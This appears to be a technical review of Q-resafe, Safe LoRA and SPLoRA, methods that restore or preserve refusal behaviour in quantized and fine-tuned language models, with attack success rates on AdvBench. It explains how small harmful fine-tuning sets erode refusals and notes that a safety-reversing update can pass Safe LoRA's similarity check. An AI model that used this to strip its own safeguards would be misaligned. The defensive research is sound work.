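The attack success rates from Chen and colleagues' tests can be used to estimate roughly how common useful pairs are. If Llama and its 4-bit LLM-QAT version behave as they did in those tests, about 17 of every 100 harmful prompts would produce a useful pair, and both models would refuse the other 83 or so. With the QLoRA version, about 42 would produce a useful pair. A trainer could check each answer for a refusal and discard the pairs in which both models refuse, but neither method includes such a filter.

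When both models refuse, the loss ignores any opening that the two refusals share. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y|x) = \sum_t \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. If both answers begin with "I can't help with that", those tokens contribute the same amount to $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ and cancel. Training then acts only on the words after the first difference. If the two refusals are identical, everything cancels and the gradient is zero. But if one model refuses and the other starts with "Sure", the difference begins at the first word, which is where training needs to act.

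Pairs in which both answers are refusals may also do harm, since they mark a good refusal as dispreferred. Lee and colleagues observed a similar problem with ordinary answers. QDPO scored lower than AWQ in some MT-Bench categories, such as writing (4.74 versus 5.39). Looking at individual answers, they found that QDPO often failed where the rounded model's answer had already been good. They suspect this happens because QDPO trains the model to reject its own good answers.

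The problem is larger with harmless prompts. One of the three calibration datasets is UltraChat, whose conversations give a model little reason to refuse, so nearly all of the resulting pairs contain two ordinary answers. Yet Chen and colleagues report that training on them restores most of Llama's refusals. The appendix also describes training pairs generated by two GPT-based services, one playing a user and the other an assistant. This may only describe how UltraChat was made, or it may mean that the training data was not produced the way the algorithm specifies.

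One possible explanation is that the pairs work as general distillation. Chen and colleagues describe them as a way to transfer the original model's abilities, and the loss partly supports this. Q-resafe samples its answers at random instead of taking the most likely one. If the quantized model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, the pushes away from its answers average out to zero on the first step. This leaves a push towards the full-precision model's answers, in the same direction as ordinary supervised training on them. Moving the weights closer to the original this way could restore some refusal behaviour even if the data contains no refusals.

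But the same loss doesn't stop when the quantized model matches the original. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the best solution for randomly sampled pairs is

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{q}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{fp}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{q}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the training target is exactly the full-precision model. At smaller values, the target exaggerates the difference between the two models. Suppose the full-precision model refuses a request 99% of the time and the quantized model 80% of the time. Their odds of refusing are 99 to 1 and 4 to 1, a ratio of 24.75. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target odds would be $4 \times 24.75^2$, or about 2,450 to 1. The exponent is $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.01$ it is 100.

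A short run will never get near that target, but the direction in which it pushes the model still matters. On requests that the original refuses slightly more often than the quantized model, long training could make the quantized model refuse more than the original did, possibly including on borderline harmless requests. Training pushes the model towards compliance on requests where rounding made it refuse more often. Checking refusal and over-refusal during the run would show when to stop.

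### Choosing 60% of the weights

At its default setting, $\tau = 0.6$, Q-resafe marks 60% of the weights for change, although Chen and colleagues describe it as changing only a small portion. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.2 would fit that description better, but in their tests the patched model then answered several times as many harmful requests. Either refusal depends on more weights than they expected, or the score used to select weights doesn't find the right ones.

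The score may not isolate the weights that matter for safety. It measures how much a weight matters for producing an answer $y$, but the paper doesn't specify which answer to use. If $y$ is a refusal of a harmful request, the score picks out weights that matter for refusing, but if it is an ordinary UltraChat reply, the score picks out weights that matter for ordinary conversation, which a safety patch should leave alone. In one experiment, the weights were identified using Alpaca-cleaned, which the appendix describes as containing both harmful and harmless interactions. Even then, a weight that matters equally for both kinds of answer would score highly. Subtracting the score on harmless answers from the score on refusals would be a more specific test.

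The score has another problem if it uses the quantized weights. It multiplies the gradient by the weight, so any weight rounded to zero scores zero, however large its gradient. If weights follow a bell curve and share a scale in blocks of 64, about 14% of them round to zero on an evenly spaced 4-bit grid and more than three-quarters at 2 bits. At 2 bits, fewer than a quarter of the weights would then score above zero, so the top 60% would include many chosen arbitrarily from those tied at zero. The paper is ambiguous about which weights the score uses, writing $W$ in one place and $Q$ in another. Using the full-precision weights would avoid the problem.

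The default also matters for a second version of Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues use with AWQ. This version involves no DPO. It finds the important weights in the full-precision model, keeps them at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. At $\tau = 0.6$, the average would be

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight},$$

which is closer to a 16-bit model than to a 4-bit one. The paper labels these results 4-bit and states no other value of $\tau$ for them. If it used the default, much of the improvement could come simply from leaving most of the model unrounded.

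### Turning a weight mask into adapter masks

The algorithm marks individual weights, but the trainer updates $A$ and $B$. MapMask is supposed to translate between them, and the paper never defines it. No exact translation exists in general. With a rank-1 adapter on a matrix of four weights, the update is

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} a_1 b_1 & a_1 b_2 \\ a_2 b_1 & a_2 b_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the mask marks only the top-left and bottom-right weights. Changing the top-left weight requires changing either $a_1$, which also changes the top-right weight, or $b_1$, which also changes the bottom-left weight. The top-right and bottom-left weights should both stay fixed.

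The simplest rule would unlock a row of $A$ if any weight in the matching row of the model is marked, and treat the columns of $B$ the same way. But if 60% of the weights in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns were marked at random, every row and column would contain a marked weight, so the rule would unlock everything and the mask would have no effect. A rule that required every weight in a row or column to be marked would unlock nothing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing $\tau$ changed both the results and the training time, so they must have used another rule, perhaps one that ranks whole rows and columns.

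Applying the mask to the product, as the paper does when it states the objective, would easily avoid this problem. The resulting term, $\text{Quant}(M_Q \odot AB)$, leaves every unmarked weight exactly as it was. The algorithm instead drops $M_Q$ and relies on the smaller masks. Restoring $M_Q$ would take one extra bit of storage per weight during training, or about 0.9 GB for 7 billion weights.

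The size of the adapter is also unclear, because the main text gives a rank of 2,048 and the appendix gives 128. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Rank | Numbers in the adapter | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.05 million | 6.25% |
| 2,048 | 16.8 million | 100% |

At rank 2,048, the adapter is as large as the matrix it adapts, so it saves no trainable parameters. The adapters, their gradients and Adam's averages would take about 61 GB at rank 2,048 and under 4 GB at rank 128, scaling up from the rank-64 figures for LLaMA-7B. The choice of rank therefore determines whether Q-resafe fits on a consumer graphics card. The two ranks may belong to different experiments, but Chen and colleagues don't say which results used which rank.

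### Keeping the patched weights at 4 bits

The last step adds a rounded update to already rounded weights. Whether the sum is still a 4-bit weight depends on the update's scale. The table shows both options for the rounded weights from the first example, which have a scale of 0.1.

| Quantized weight | Update from $AB$ | Sum with the same scale | Sum with a separate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.760 |
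| −0.3 | −0.02 | −0.3 | −0.317 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.009 |

If the updates use the same scale as the weights, the updates and the sums are all multiples of 0.1. But three of the four updates are smaller than half a step and round to zero, and the remaining one raises the first weight to code 8, above the limit of 7. The software would have to clip that weight back to 0.7, which cancels the update. With a separate, finer scale, the updates don't round to zero, but the sums fall between the levels of the original grid. Storing the sums exactly would require two 4-bit matrices or a return to 16 bits.

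Adding an update is even harder in other formats. NF4's levels are unevenly spaced, so the sum of two levels is usually not a level. For example, 0.246 and 0.338 add up to 0.584, and the nearest level is 0.563. AQLM allows a fixed number of table entries for each group of weights, and adding an update in the same format would exceed that number.

Chen and colleagues list the patched 4-bit Llama at 3.5 GB, the size of about 7 billion weights at 4 bits each. This suggests that they store a single 4-bit matrix, since two would take about 7 GB. They could get one by rounding the total, $\text{Quant}(Q^0 + AB)$, instead of just the update. The result would always be on the 4-bit grid, but rounding would still erase small updates. That is a serious risk at such a low learning rate, as Sandha and colleagues found with their 4-bit layers.

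Training through this rounding step also needs a rule for the gradient. The algorithm doesn't specify one, but the straight-through estimator (STE) is the obvious choice. $A$ and $B$ would never change without it, whereas with it they accumulate small changes until some of them cross half a step.

On their project page, Chen and colleagues divide the code into one part that protects safety-related weights during quantization and another that trains with the DPO-based loss. The short descriptions there don't explain the mask mapping, the rank or the rounding of the sum, so anyone reproducing Q-resafe has to settle all three before comparing results with the published ones.

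## What Q-resafe achieved at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

With harmless training data, Q-resafe brought the 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat close to its original level of refusal. The patched model answered 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the full-precision model and 16.9% to 42.3% for the 4-bit models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without a safety objective. Gemma-7B-Instruct answered 10.1% after Q-resafe, compared with 9.2% before quantization. But plain DPO restored about as much refusal in the same paper, so the main advantage of Q-resafe's masks and importance scores is shorter training time.

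### Results by bit-width

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama at four bit-widths. All methods use UltraChat as training data except AWQ, which involves no training.

| Bit-width | Q-resafe | LLM-QAT | AWQ | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.6% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4-bit | 1.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3-bit | 5.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
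| 2-bit | 12.4% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

The 8-bit and 4-bit results for Q-resafe are nearly the same. If the test used all 520 AdvBench instructions, they differ by about one answer. Q-resafe works less well below 4 bits, and the 2-bit model answers about 64 of the 520 instructions.

Chen and colleagues don't say which quantized model they patched for this comparison, and the paper contains conflicting clues. In a related experiment, the unpatched model has an ASR of 42.2%, almost the same as QLoRA's. But they list the patched 4-bit model at 3.5 GB, which matches the size they give for LLM-QAT rather than QLoRA's 2.8 GB.

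The starting model matters for judging how much the patch repaired. The share of lost refusal that it restored is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - 0.3}.$$

With QLoRA as the starting point, this share falls from 97% at 8 bits to 85% at 2 bits, and with LLM-QAT it falls from 91% to 67%.

The 2-bit figures are also hard to interpret because the paper reports no helpfulness scores below 4 bits. In the LoftQ experiments, QLoRA on 2-bit Llama-2-7B failed to converge, so the 2-bit QLoRA model here may have produced a lot of nonsense. Text-matching rules usually count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense would raise the ASR. Part of the drop from 82.0% to 12.4% could therefore come from teaching a broken model to produce refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues checked their scoring rule against the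 HarmBench classifier only at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

They also suggest that the damage begins to level off at very low bit-widths, with the steepest rise between 4 and 3 bits. This is true of QLoRA and AWQ, but for AQLM, LLM-QAT and Q-resafe itself, the ASR rises more between 3 and 2 bits than between 4 and 3.

### Results with harmful data

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the data they had used to stress-test the other methods: 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and the 10 examples that teach absolute obedience. The 4-bit results for Q-resafe are below.

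| Model | 16-bit original | 10 harmful examples | 50 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples | 10 obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 13.5% | 13.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma | 9.2% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 14.7% |

These are large improvements on the unpatched models. After 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit QLoRA and LLM-QAT versions of Llama answered more than 90% of requests. Using 8 bits instead of 4 lowers Q-resafe's ASR on Llama by only 0.9 to 2.4 points.

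It is less clear what the experiment shows, because the paper's description fits two procedures. The researchers may have tuned the quantized model on harmful answers and then patched it with Q-resafe, in which case the results show that Q-resafe can repair a badly damaged model. Or they may have run Q-resafe directly on the harmful dataset. Q-resafe ignores a dataset's own answers, so the model would never have seen the harmful ones, while the other methods trained on them. Much of the gap would then come from the difference in data, and a developer could get similar protection by deleting the harmful answers before training.

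Llama's ASR was also surprisingly high after patching with harmful prompts, at more than seven times the 1.8% it reached with UltraChat. Harmful prompts should teach refusal better than harmless ones. The model may have been more damaged before patching, or the patch may have been trained for too few steps, since so few examples allow far less training than a large chat dataset.

The harmful training examples and the test requests both come from AdvBench, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them separate. If the test included all 520 instructions, the run with 100 examples had already trained the model on 19% of them. This overlap could make the patch look more effective than it would be on new requests.

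### Patches on NF4, FP4 and LLM.int8()

Chen and colleagues also patched models quantized in three formats from the bitsandbytes software library: QLoRA's NF4; FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format; and LLM.int8(), which stores most weights in 8 bits.

| Llama or Gemma not specified | FP4 | NF4 | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before patching | 35.2% | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| ASR after patching | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

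The unpatched models differ by 16 points and the patched ones by less than 1, so the result of patching hardly depends on how much the format had reduced refusals. This is useful to developers because many people load models in these formats without further training.

All three patched models still answer harmful requests at about three times the 1.8% rate in the main experiment. Even the model in the 8-bit format answers 5.2% of them, compared with 1.6% for the main 8-bit result. The paper doesn't name the model, the training data or the test prompt for this comparison, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

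### Supervised training, DPO and Q-resafe

To test whether Q-resafe improves on simpler methods, Chen and colleagues trained two 4-bit Llama models for two epochs on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. One model came from LLM-QAT and the other from QLoRA. They compared supervised fine-tuning, plain DPO and Q-resafe with 60% of the weights marked for change.

| Starting model | Supervised | Plain DPO | Q-resafe |
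|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 12.4% in 8.4 GPU-hours | 1.5% in 9.6 GPU-hours | 1.6% in 1.2 GPU-hours |
| QLoRA | 26.9% in 3.4 GPU-hours | 2.4% in 3.8 GPU-hours | 2.4% in 1.2 GPU-hours |

Plain DPO restores as much refusal as Q-resafe on both models. The choice of loss matters far more than the mask. Supervised training removes about a third of the QLoRA model's excess ASR, while DPO removes 95%. One likely reason is that DPO also pushes the model away from its own bad answers. But the paper doesn't specify which answers the supervised runs used. If they trained on Alpaca's own replies, which contain few refusals, the comparison would be biased against supervised training.

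Q-resafe's advantage is speed, by a factor of 8 on the LLM-QAT model and 3.2 on the QLoRA model. Supervised training and DPO take about two and a half times as long on the LLM-QAT model as on the QLoRA model, which suggests that they updated all the weights of the first but only adapters on the second. Q-resafe trains adapters on both, which probably explains why its advantage is larger on the LLM-QAT model. The QLoRA row is therefore the fairer comparison, and a developer with an LLM-QAT model could probably save much of the time by running plain DPO with adapters.

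### How much the mask saves

Another experiment varied $\tau$, the share of weights marked for change, where $\tau = 0$ means no patch and $\tau = 1$ means every weight is marked.

| Share of weights marked | ASR | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | none | 6.4 |

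Marking 60% of the weights instead of all of them saves 0.9 GPU-hours and raises the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.2 points, which is a good tradeoff. Marking only 20% saves another 0.7 GPU-hours, but the patched model answers nearly eight times as many harmful requests.

In this experiment, MT-Bench scores rise steadily with the share of weights trained. The mask therefore reduces helpfulness, although it was meant to protect it by leaving most weights unchanged. The only benefit of the mask that these results support is saving time.

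Chen and colleagues cite the jump in ASR to 42.2% at $\tau = 0$ as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial, but that model received no training. The run that trained all the weights, without identifying which were safety-critical, tied for the lowest ASR. A better test would train a random 60% of the weights. If ASR were still near 1.8%, the importance score would add nothing.

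The times are oddly close to proportional to $\tau$. 20% of 2.1 hours is 0.42 hours, and the reported time is 0.5. Most of the computation in adapter training is passing text forward through the frozen model and passing gradients back. Freezing some adapter entries removes little of this, so the time should fall only slightly. Skipping whole layers or running fewer steps could save more time, but the paper describes neither.

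The mask also can't explain most of the time Q-resafe saves over plain DPO. On the QLoRA model, Q-resafe takes 1.2 hours and DPO takes 3.8, and the mask accounts for at most 0.9 of the 2.6 hours saved. Without the mask, Q-resafe is essentially DPO with adapters, so it should take about as long as DPO, but it takes only 2.1 hours. Some difference is expected because the mask experiment lists one epoch of UltraChat and the DPO comparison lists two of Alpaca. But then it is strange that Q-resafe takes 1.2 hours in both.

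### The cost of generating the pairs

One pass over the roughly 200,000 conversations in Ultrachat_200k would take more than 1.2 GPU-hours. The A100 GPUs used for the experiments can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ in 1.2 hours. Adapter training with DPO on a 7-billion-weight model needs roughly $4.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, counting the forward pass, the backward pass and the reference model. That allows at most about 32 million tokens, or 160 per conversation. Those 160 tokens would have to include two answers, each with its own copy of the prompt, and real training rarely reaches even half the maximum speed. The researchers probably used a much smaller sample.

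Q-resafe also has to generate its training pairs. Chen and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but it could easily take longer than the training. If each of the two models generates 200 tokens for each of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 instructions, the total is about 21 million tokens. At 2,500 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a 7-billion-weight model processing many prompts at once, that takes 2.3 GPU-hours.

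Plain DPO also needs preference pairs. If it used the same ones as Q-resafe, generating them would add the same time to both methods and reduce Q-resafe's relative advantage. On the QLoRA model, the totals would be 6.1 hours for DPO and 3.5 for Q-resafe, so the speedup would fall from 3.2 times to 1.7. Reusing pairs across several runs would reduce this effect, but following the algorithm exactly requires new rejected answers for each newly quantized model.

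Even 6.1 hours on one data-centre GPU is little compute compared with a language model's original training. The time saved matters most to someone who patches many models or repeats the patch after every update. For a single model, plain DPO with adapters seems safer, because it gives the same ASR and avoids the undefined step that turns the weight mask into adapter masks.

### A helpfulness score above the original's

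Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, using GPT-4 as the judge for both. The table gives the scores for the 4-bit patched models. The harmful-data column refers to the experiment with up to 100 harmful examples.

| Model and test | 16-bit original | Patched, harmless data | Patched, harmful data | Patched, obedience data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MT-Bench | 6.65 | 7.14 | 6.59 | 6.63 |
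| Llama, AlpacaEval | 71.37% | 69.70% | 68.51% | 67.88% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.75 | 6.21 | 6.19 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval | 66.53% | 66.32% | 63.77% | 63.85% |

The patched models lose little helpfulness. Llama's AlpacaEval score drops from 71.37% to 69.70%, which could be due to chance. The benchmark has 805 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The drops with harmful or obedience data are somewhat larger, at 2.7 to 3.5 points.

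The MT-Bench scores with harmless data are more surprising, because both 4-bit models beat their originals by about half a point. A patch that only repaired rounding damage would bring the score back towards 6.65 but not above it. The gains are probably not due to chance, because the 8-bit versions improve too (7.29 for Llama and 6.82 for Gemma) and the score keeps rising as more weights are trained.

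The training data is the most likely cause. With harmful or obedience data, the same method leaves the MT-Bench score almost unchanged, and only UltraChat raises it above the original. UltraChat contains long conversations written by GPT models, and the judge is also a GPT model, so it may give higher scores to answers in a similar style. MT-Bench also includes a follow-up to each question, and training on conversations could help with those. AlpacaEval has no follow-ups, and its scores don't rise.

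This explanation is incomplete, because LLM-QAT and QLoRA also trained on UltraChat and scored only 6.71 and 6.44 on Llama. The paper's appendix hints that Q-resafe's preferred answers came from a stronger GPT model rather than from the original Llama, which may be why it gained more. If so, some of the restored refusal could also have come from the GPT model, and the experiment would be weaker evidence of what a quantized model can learn from its original version.

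According to the appendix, helpfulness in the harmless-data experiment was measured after further tuning on 100 harmful examples. If this description is literally accurate, the model that scored 7.14 for helpfulness was not the one with an ASR of 1.8%.

Neither test measures over-refusal, and Chen and colleagues did not run one that does. Over-refusal is a risk because long training with Q-resafe's loss can make a model refuse more often than the original model did.

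### The AWQ version without training

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used the second version of Q-resafe, which skips DPO and keeps the important weights at 16 bits. They tested it under the decoding attack, and the table shows the average ASR across the six settings they report.

| Model | 16-bit original | AWQ, 4-bit | Q-resafe for AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma | 9.7% | 15.9% | 10.3% |

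The method removes nearly all of the increase in harmful answers caused by rounding. Llama still answers a quarter of harmful requests under this attack, as it did before quantization, so the method doesn't make the models safe. The 8-bit version of Llama answers 22.5% on average, slightly fewer than the original. Keeping some weights unrounded shouldn't make a model safer than one with no rounding, so differences of about 2 points probably mean little here.

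If the default setting applied, this version left 60% of the weights unrounded, and almost any 60% might have restored refusal. The helpfulness scores are some evidence against that, because leaving random weights unrounded should restore helpfulness along with refusal. Llama's MT-Bench score rose only from 6.51 to 6.52, compared with 6.65 for the original model. The selected weights may therefore matter more for refusal than for ordinary answers, but the evidence is weak because a gap of 0.14 is small for MT-Bench and Gemma recovered nearly half of its MT-Bench loss. The AlpacaEval scores don't resolve this either, because the paper's tables swap AWQ's 4-bit and 8-bit scores for Llama (68.37% and 69.42%).

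The text also understates the damage AWQ did, giving the largest rise in Llama's ASR as 7.3 points when the table shows 17.3. For Q-resafe, it gives rises of 0.8 points on Llama and 0.4 on Gemma, but the largest in the table are 1.3 and 0.8.

### Evidence from other groups

All the results above come from the group that designed Q-resafe. Two later papers could have checked them independently, but neither included Q-resafe in its experiments. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* criticizes Q-resafe for needing curated data, among other things, but compares its method only with ordinary post-training quantization. *Q-realign* tests Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench requests, a set-up close to Chen and colleagues', but its baselines are defences designed for full-precision fine-tuning.

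A useful replication would use newer models and more than one set of harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023 and Gemma-7B-Instruct from early 2024, and neither writes out long reasoning before answering. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses four safety datasets, including one with 939 instructions that a model should refuse and another with harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Since Q-resafe's training data are mostly in English, the Korean and Arabic requests could be used to test whether the restored refusals carry over to other languages.

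## Fine-tuning a quantized model for a task without losing refusal

Q-resafe repairs a quantized model's refusals, but later training can undo the repair. For example, a company might train a QLoRA adapter on its own examples so that a 4-bit chat model can summarize customer calls. Nothing in those examples rewards refusal, so refusal can weaken as the model learns to summarize. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats this as a constrained optimization problem, in which the trainer improves the model on the task while preserving its behaviour on harmful prompts.

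A few harmful examples make the erosion much worse. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small set of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8%. *Q-realign* notes that unsafe text in a training set can be hard to detect, so the company may not know that its data contain such examples.

One remedy for lost refusal is to add refusals to the task data. *Q-realign* instead repairs the tuned model through a new quantization step, while Safe LoRA and similar methods edit the adapter.

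### Safe LoRA's projection

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two models that many developers publish: a base model that only predicts text, and the chat model built from it. The method runs after the adapter's training and treats each adapted layer separately:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get $V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
2. Build the projection matrix $\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.
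3. Multiply the adapter's update $\Delta W = AB$ by this matrix to get the projected update $\hat{C}\Delta W$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat{C}\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert \hat{C}\Delta W\rVert_F}.$$

5. If $s$ is below a threshold $t$, replace the update with its projection. Otherwise leave it alone.

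The inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The projected update equals $(\hat{C}A)B$, so the new adapter is the same size as the old one.

Hsu and colleagues assume that $V$ captures the directions in which safety training moved the weights, and that updates in other directions put refusal at risk. Yang, Zhang and colleagues support this in *AsFT*, where they observe that weight changes at right angles to the difference between the aligned and unaligned models' weights quickly damage safety.

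A layer with only two weights shows how the projection works. Suppose they are (0.50, 0.30) in the base model and (0.53, 0.34) in the chat model. Then $V$ is (0.03, 0.04), and

$$\hat{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Adapter update | Projected update | Similarity | Result with a threshold of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01) | (0.012, 0.016) | 0.89 | Kept |
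| (0.05, −0.03) | (0.0036, 0.0048) | 0.10 | Replaced |
| (−0.03, −0.04) | (−0.03, −0.04) | 1.00 | Kept |

The update (−0.03, −0.04) exactly reverses the safety training and returns the layer to its base weights, yet it gets a perfect similarity score. The projection preserves any update along the line, whichever way the update points, so the score can never be negative. Checking the sign of $\langle \Delta W, V\rangle_F$ would catch this case.

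### The faster matrix

The exact formula doesn't work for square matrices, such as the query and value matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat. If a square $V$ has an inverse, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. If $V$ has no inverse, $V^\top V$ has no inverse either, so the formula is undefined.

In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama on 100 harmful examples and nothing else. GPT-4 gave the model a harmfulness score of 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and 1.18 after projection with $\hat{C}$. The matrix their software computed therefore can't have been the identity. Numerical error is a likely reason, since inverting a nearly singular matrix magnifies small errors.

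Their main experiments use a cheaper matrix,

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

which takes 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17. It isn't a true projection, because it also rescales the update. In the two-weight example, $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is 0.05, so $C$ shrinks every projected update to a twentieth of its proper size. The cosine similarity ignores length and stays the same.

The shrinkage should be severe in a real model. For a square matrix with $n$ rows, $C$'s scaling factors (its eigenvalues) average $\lVert V\rVert_F/n$, the root-mean-square entry of $V$. Weights in a model like Llama-2-7B mostly have magnitudes of a few hundredths, and safety training changes them by less than that. Replacing an update with $C\Delta W$ should therefore nearly delete it, unless the update lies along the few directions in which $V$ is largest.

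The results on purely harmful data fit this calculation. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the update in every adapted layer, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same as the untuned model's. The MT-Bench score was 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the untuned model. Discarding the adapter would have worked about as well. That loss doesn't matter when the training taught the model nothing useful, but an adapter trained for a real task is only worth keeping if most of its layers stay unchanged.

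### Results on task data at full precision

Hsu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, using 1,000 dialogues with and without 100 harmful examples mixed in. With a threshold of 0.35, they replaced the updates in 7 layers, about 11% of those with adapters. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100, which measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

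| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 16-bit | ROUGE-1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 34 | 3.03% |
| LoRA, clean data | 49.57 | 9.70% |
| Safe LoRA, clean data | 50.96 | 3.94% |
| LoRA, harmful examples added | 50.66 | 45.45% |
| Safe LoRA, harmful examples added | 49.79 | 8.79% |

Most of the lost refusal comes back with almost no drop in summary quality, so a few layers seem to account for much of the damage. The right number of layers depends on the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed replacements in about 35% of its adapted layers, and its ASR fell only from 20.61% to 10.30%. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which uses Safe LoRA as a baseline, tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. Hsu and colleagues call the method data-free. The projection needs no data, but choosing a good threshold takes both a safety test and a task test.

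Harder tasks show larger losses in accuracy. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) tested Safe LoRA on four Llama and Qwen models at 16 bits, using 1,840 unsafe prompts and an automatic safety judge. After ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the prompts. The safest Safe LoRA version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but its accuracy fell to 49.7%. Another version, chosen for accuracy, had a much better balance, with 67.8% accuracy and 3.2% harmful answers.

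Safe LoRA made one model less accurate and slightly more likely to give harmful answers. After training on science questions with ordinary LoRA, Qwen-3-8B had 77.7% accuracy and a 5.7% harmful-answer rate. With the safest Safe LoRA version, accuracy was 67.8% and the harmful-answer rate was 6.6%.

### Deleting layers instead of projecting them

SPLoRA, from Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, deletes the adapter from suspicious layers. For each layer, it measures the distance $d$ between the update and its projection, and converts it into a score:

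$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{\text{IQR}}\,(d - \bar{d}).$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance over all layers, $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Ao and colleagues delete the 10 layers with the highest scores.

Everything in the score except the distance $d$ is the same for every layer, so the score ranks layers in the same order as distance alone. In practice, SPLoRA differs from Safe LoRA because distance depends on the size of an update, while cosine similarity does not. If two updates point the same way, SPLoRA is more likely to delete the larger one.

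Ao and colleagues also tried replacing the selected updates with their projections instead of deleting them. On the mixture of dialogues and harmful examples, replacement gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an ASR of 6.73% and a ROUGE-1 score of 31.12, compared with 6.92% and 30.86 for deletion. Choosing the right layers seems to matter much more than whether their updates are replaced or deleted.

ASR fell from 7.93% with 5 layers deleted to 6.92% with 10, then rose to 7.56% with 15 and 8.62% with 20. The rise is unexpected, because deleting every adapter would restore the untuned model, whose ASR was 5.22%. Differences of a point or two in these experiments are probably noise.

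According to Le, SaLoRA, from Li, Si and colleagues, adds a fixed safety module with precomputed weights on top of the trainable matrices $A$ and $B$. This is meant to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts while the adapter learns the task. SaLoRA doesn't need a base model for comparison.

### Safe LoRA and SPLoRA on a GPTQ model

Le tested whether these methods still work when the model under the adapter is quantized. He trained adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat, both at full precision and quantized with GPTQ, on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

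| Model | Method | ROUGE-1 | ASR | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | LoRA | 41.23 | 89.42% | 4.82 |
| Full precision | Safe LoRA | 45.20 | 0.19% | 1.01 |
| Full precision | SPLoRA | 42.74 | 0.38% | 1.02 |
| GPTQ | LoRA | 44.39 | 83.65% | 4.80 |
| GPTQ | Safe LoRA | 44.07 | 0.19% | 1.03 |
| GPTQ | SPLoRA | 42.88 | 0% | 1.00 |

Every ASR in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 520, the number of prompts in AdvBench. If Le used those prompts, the quantized model answered 435 of them after ordinary LoRA, one after Safe LoRA and none after SPLoRA. The difference is too large to be chance and shows that both safety methods can work on at least one quantized model.

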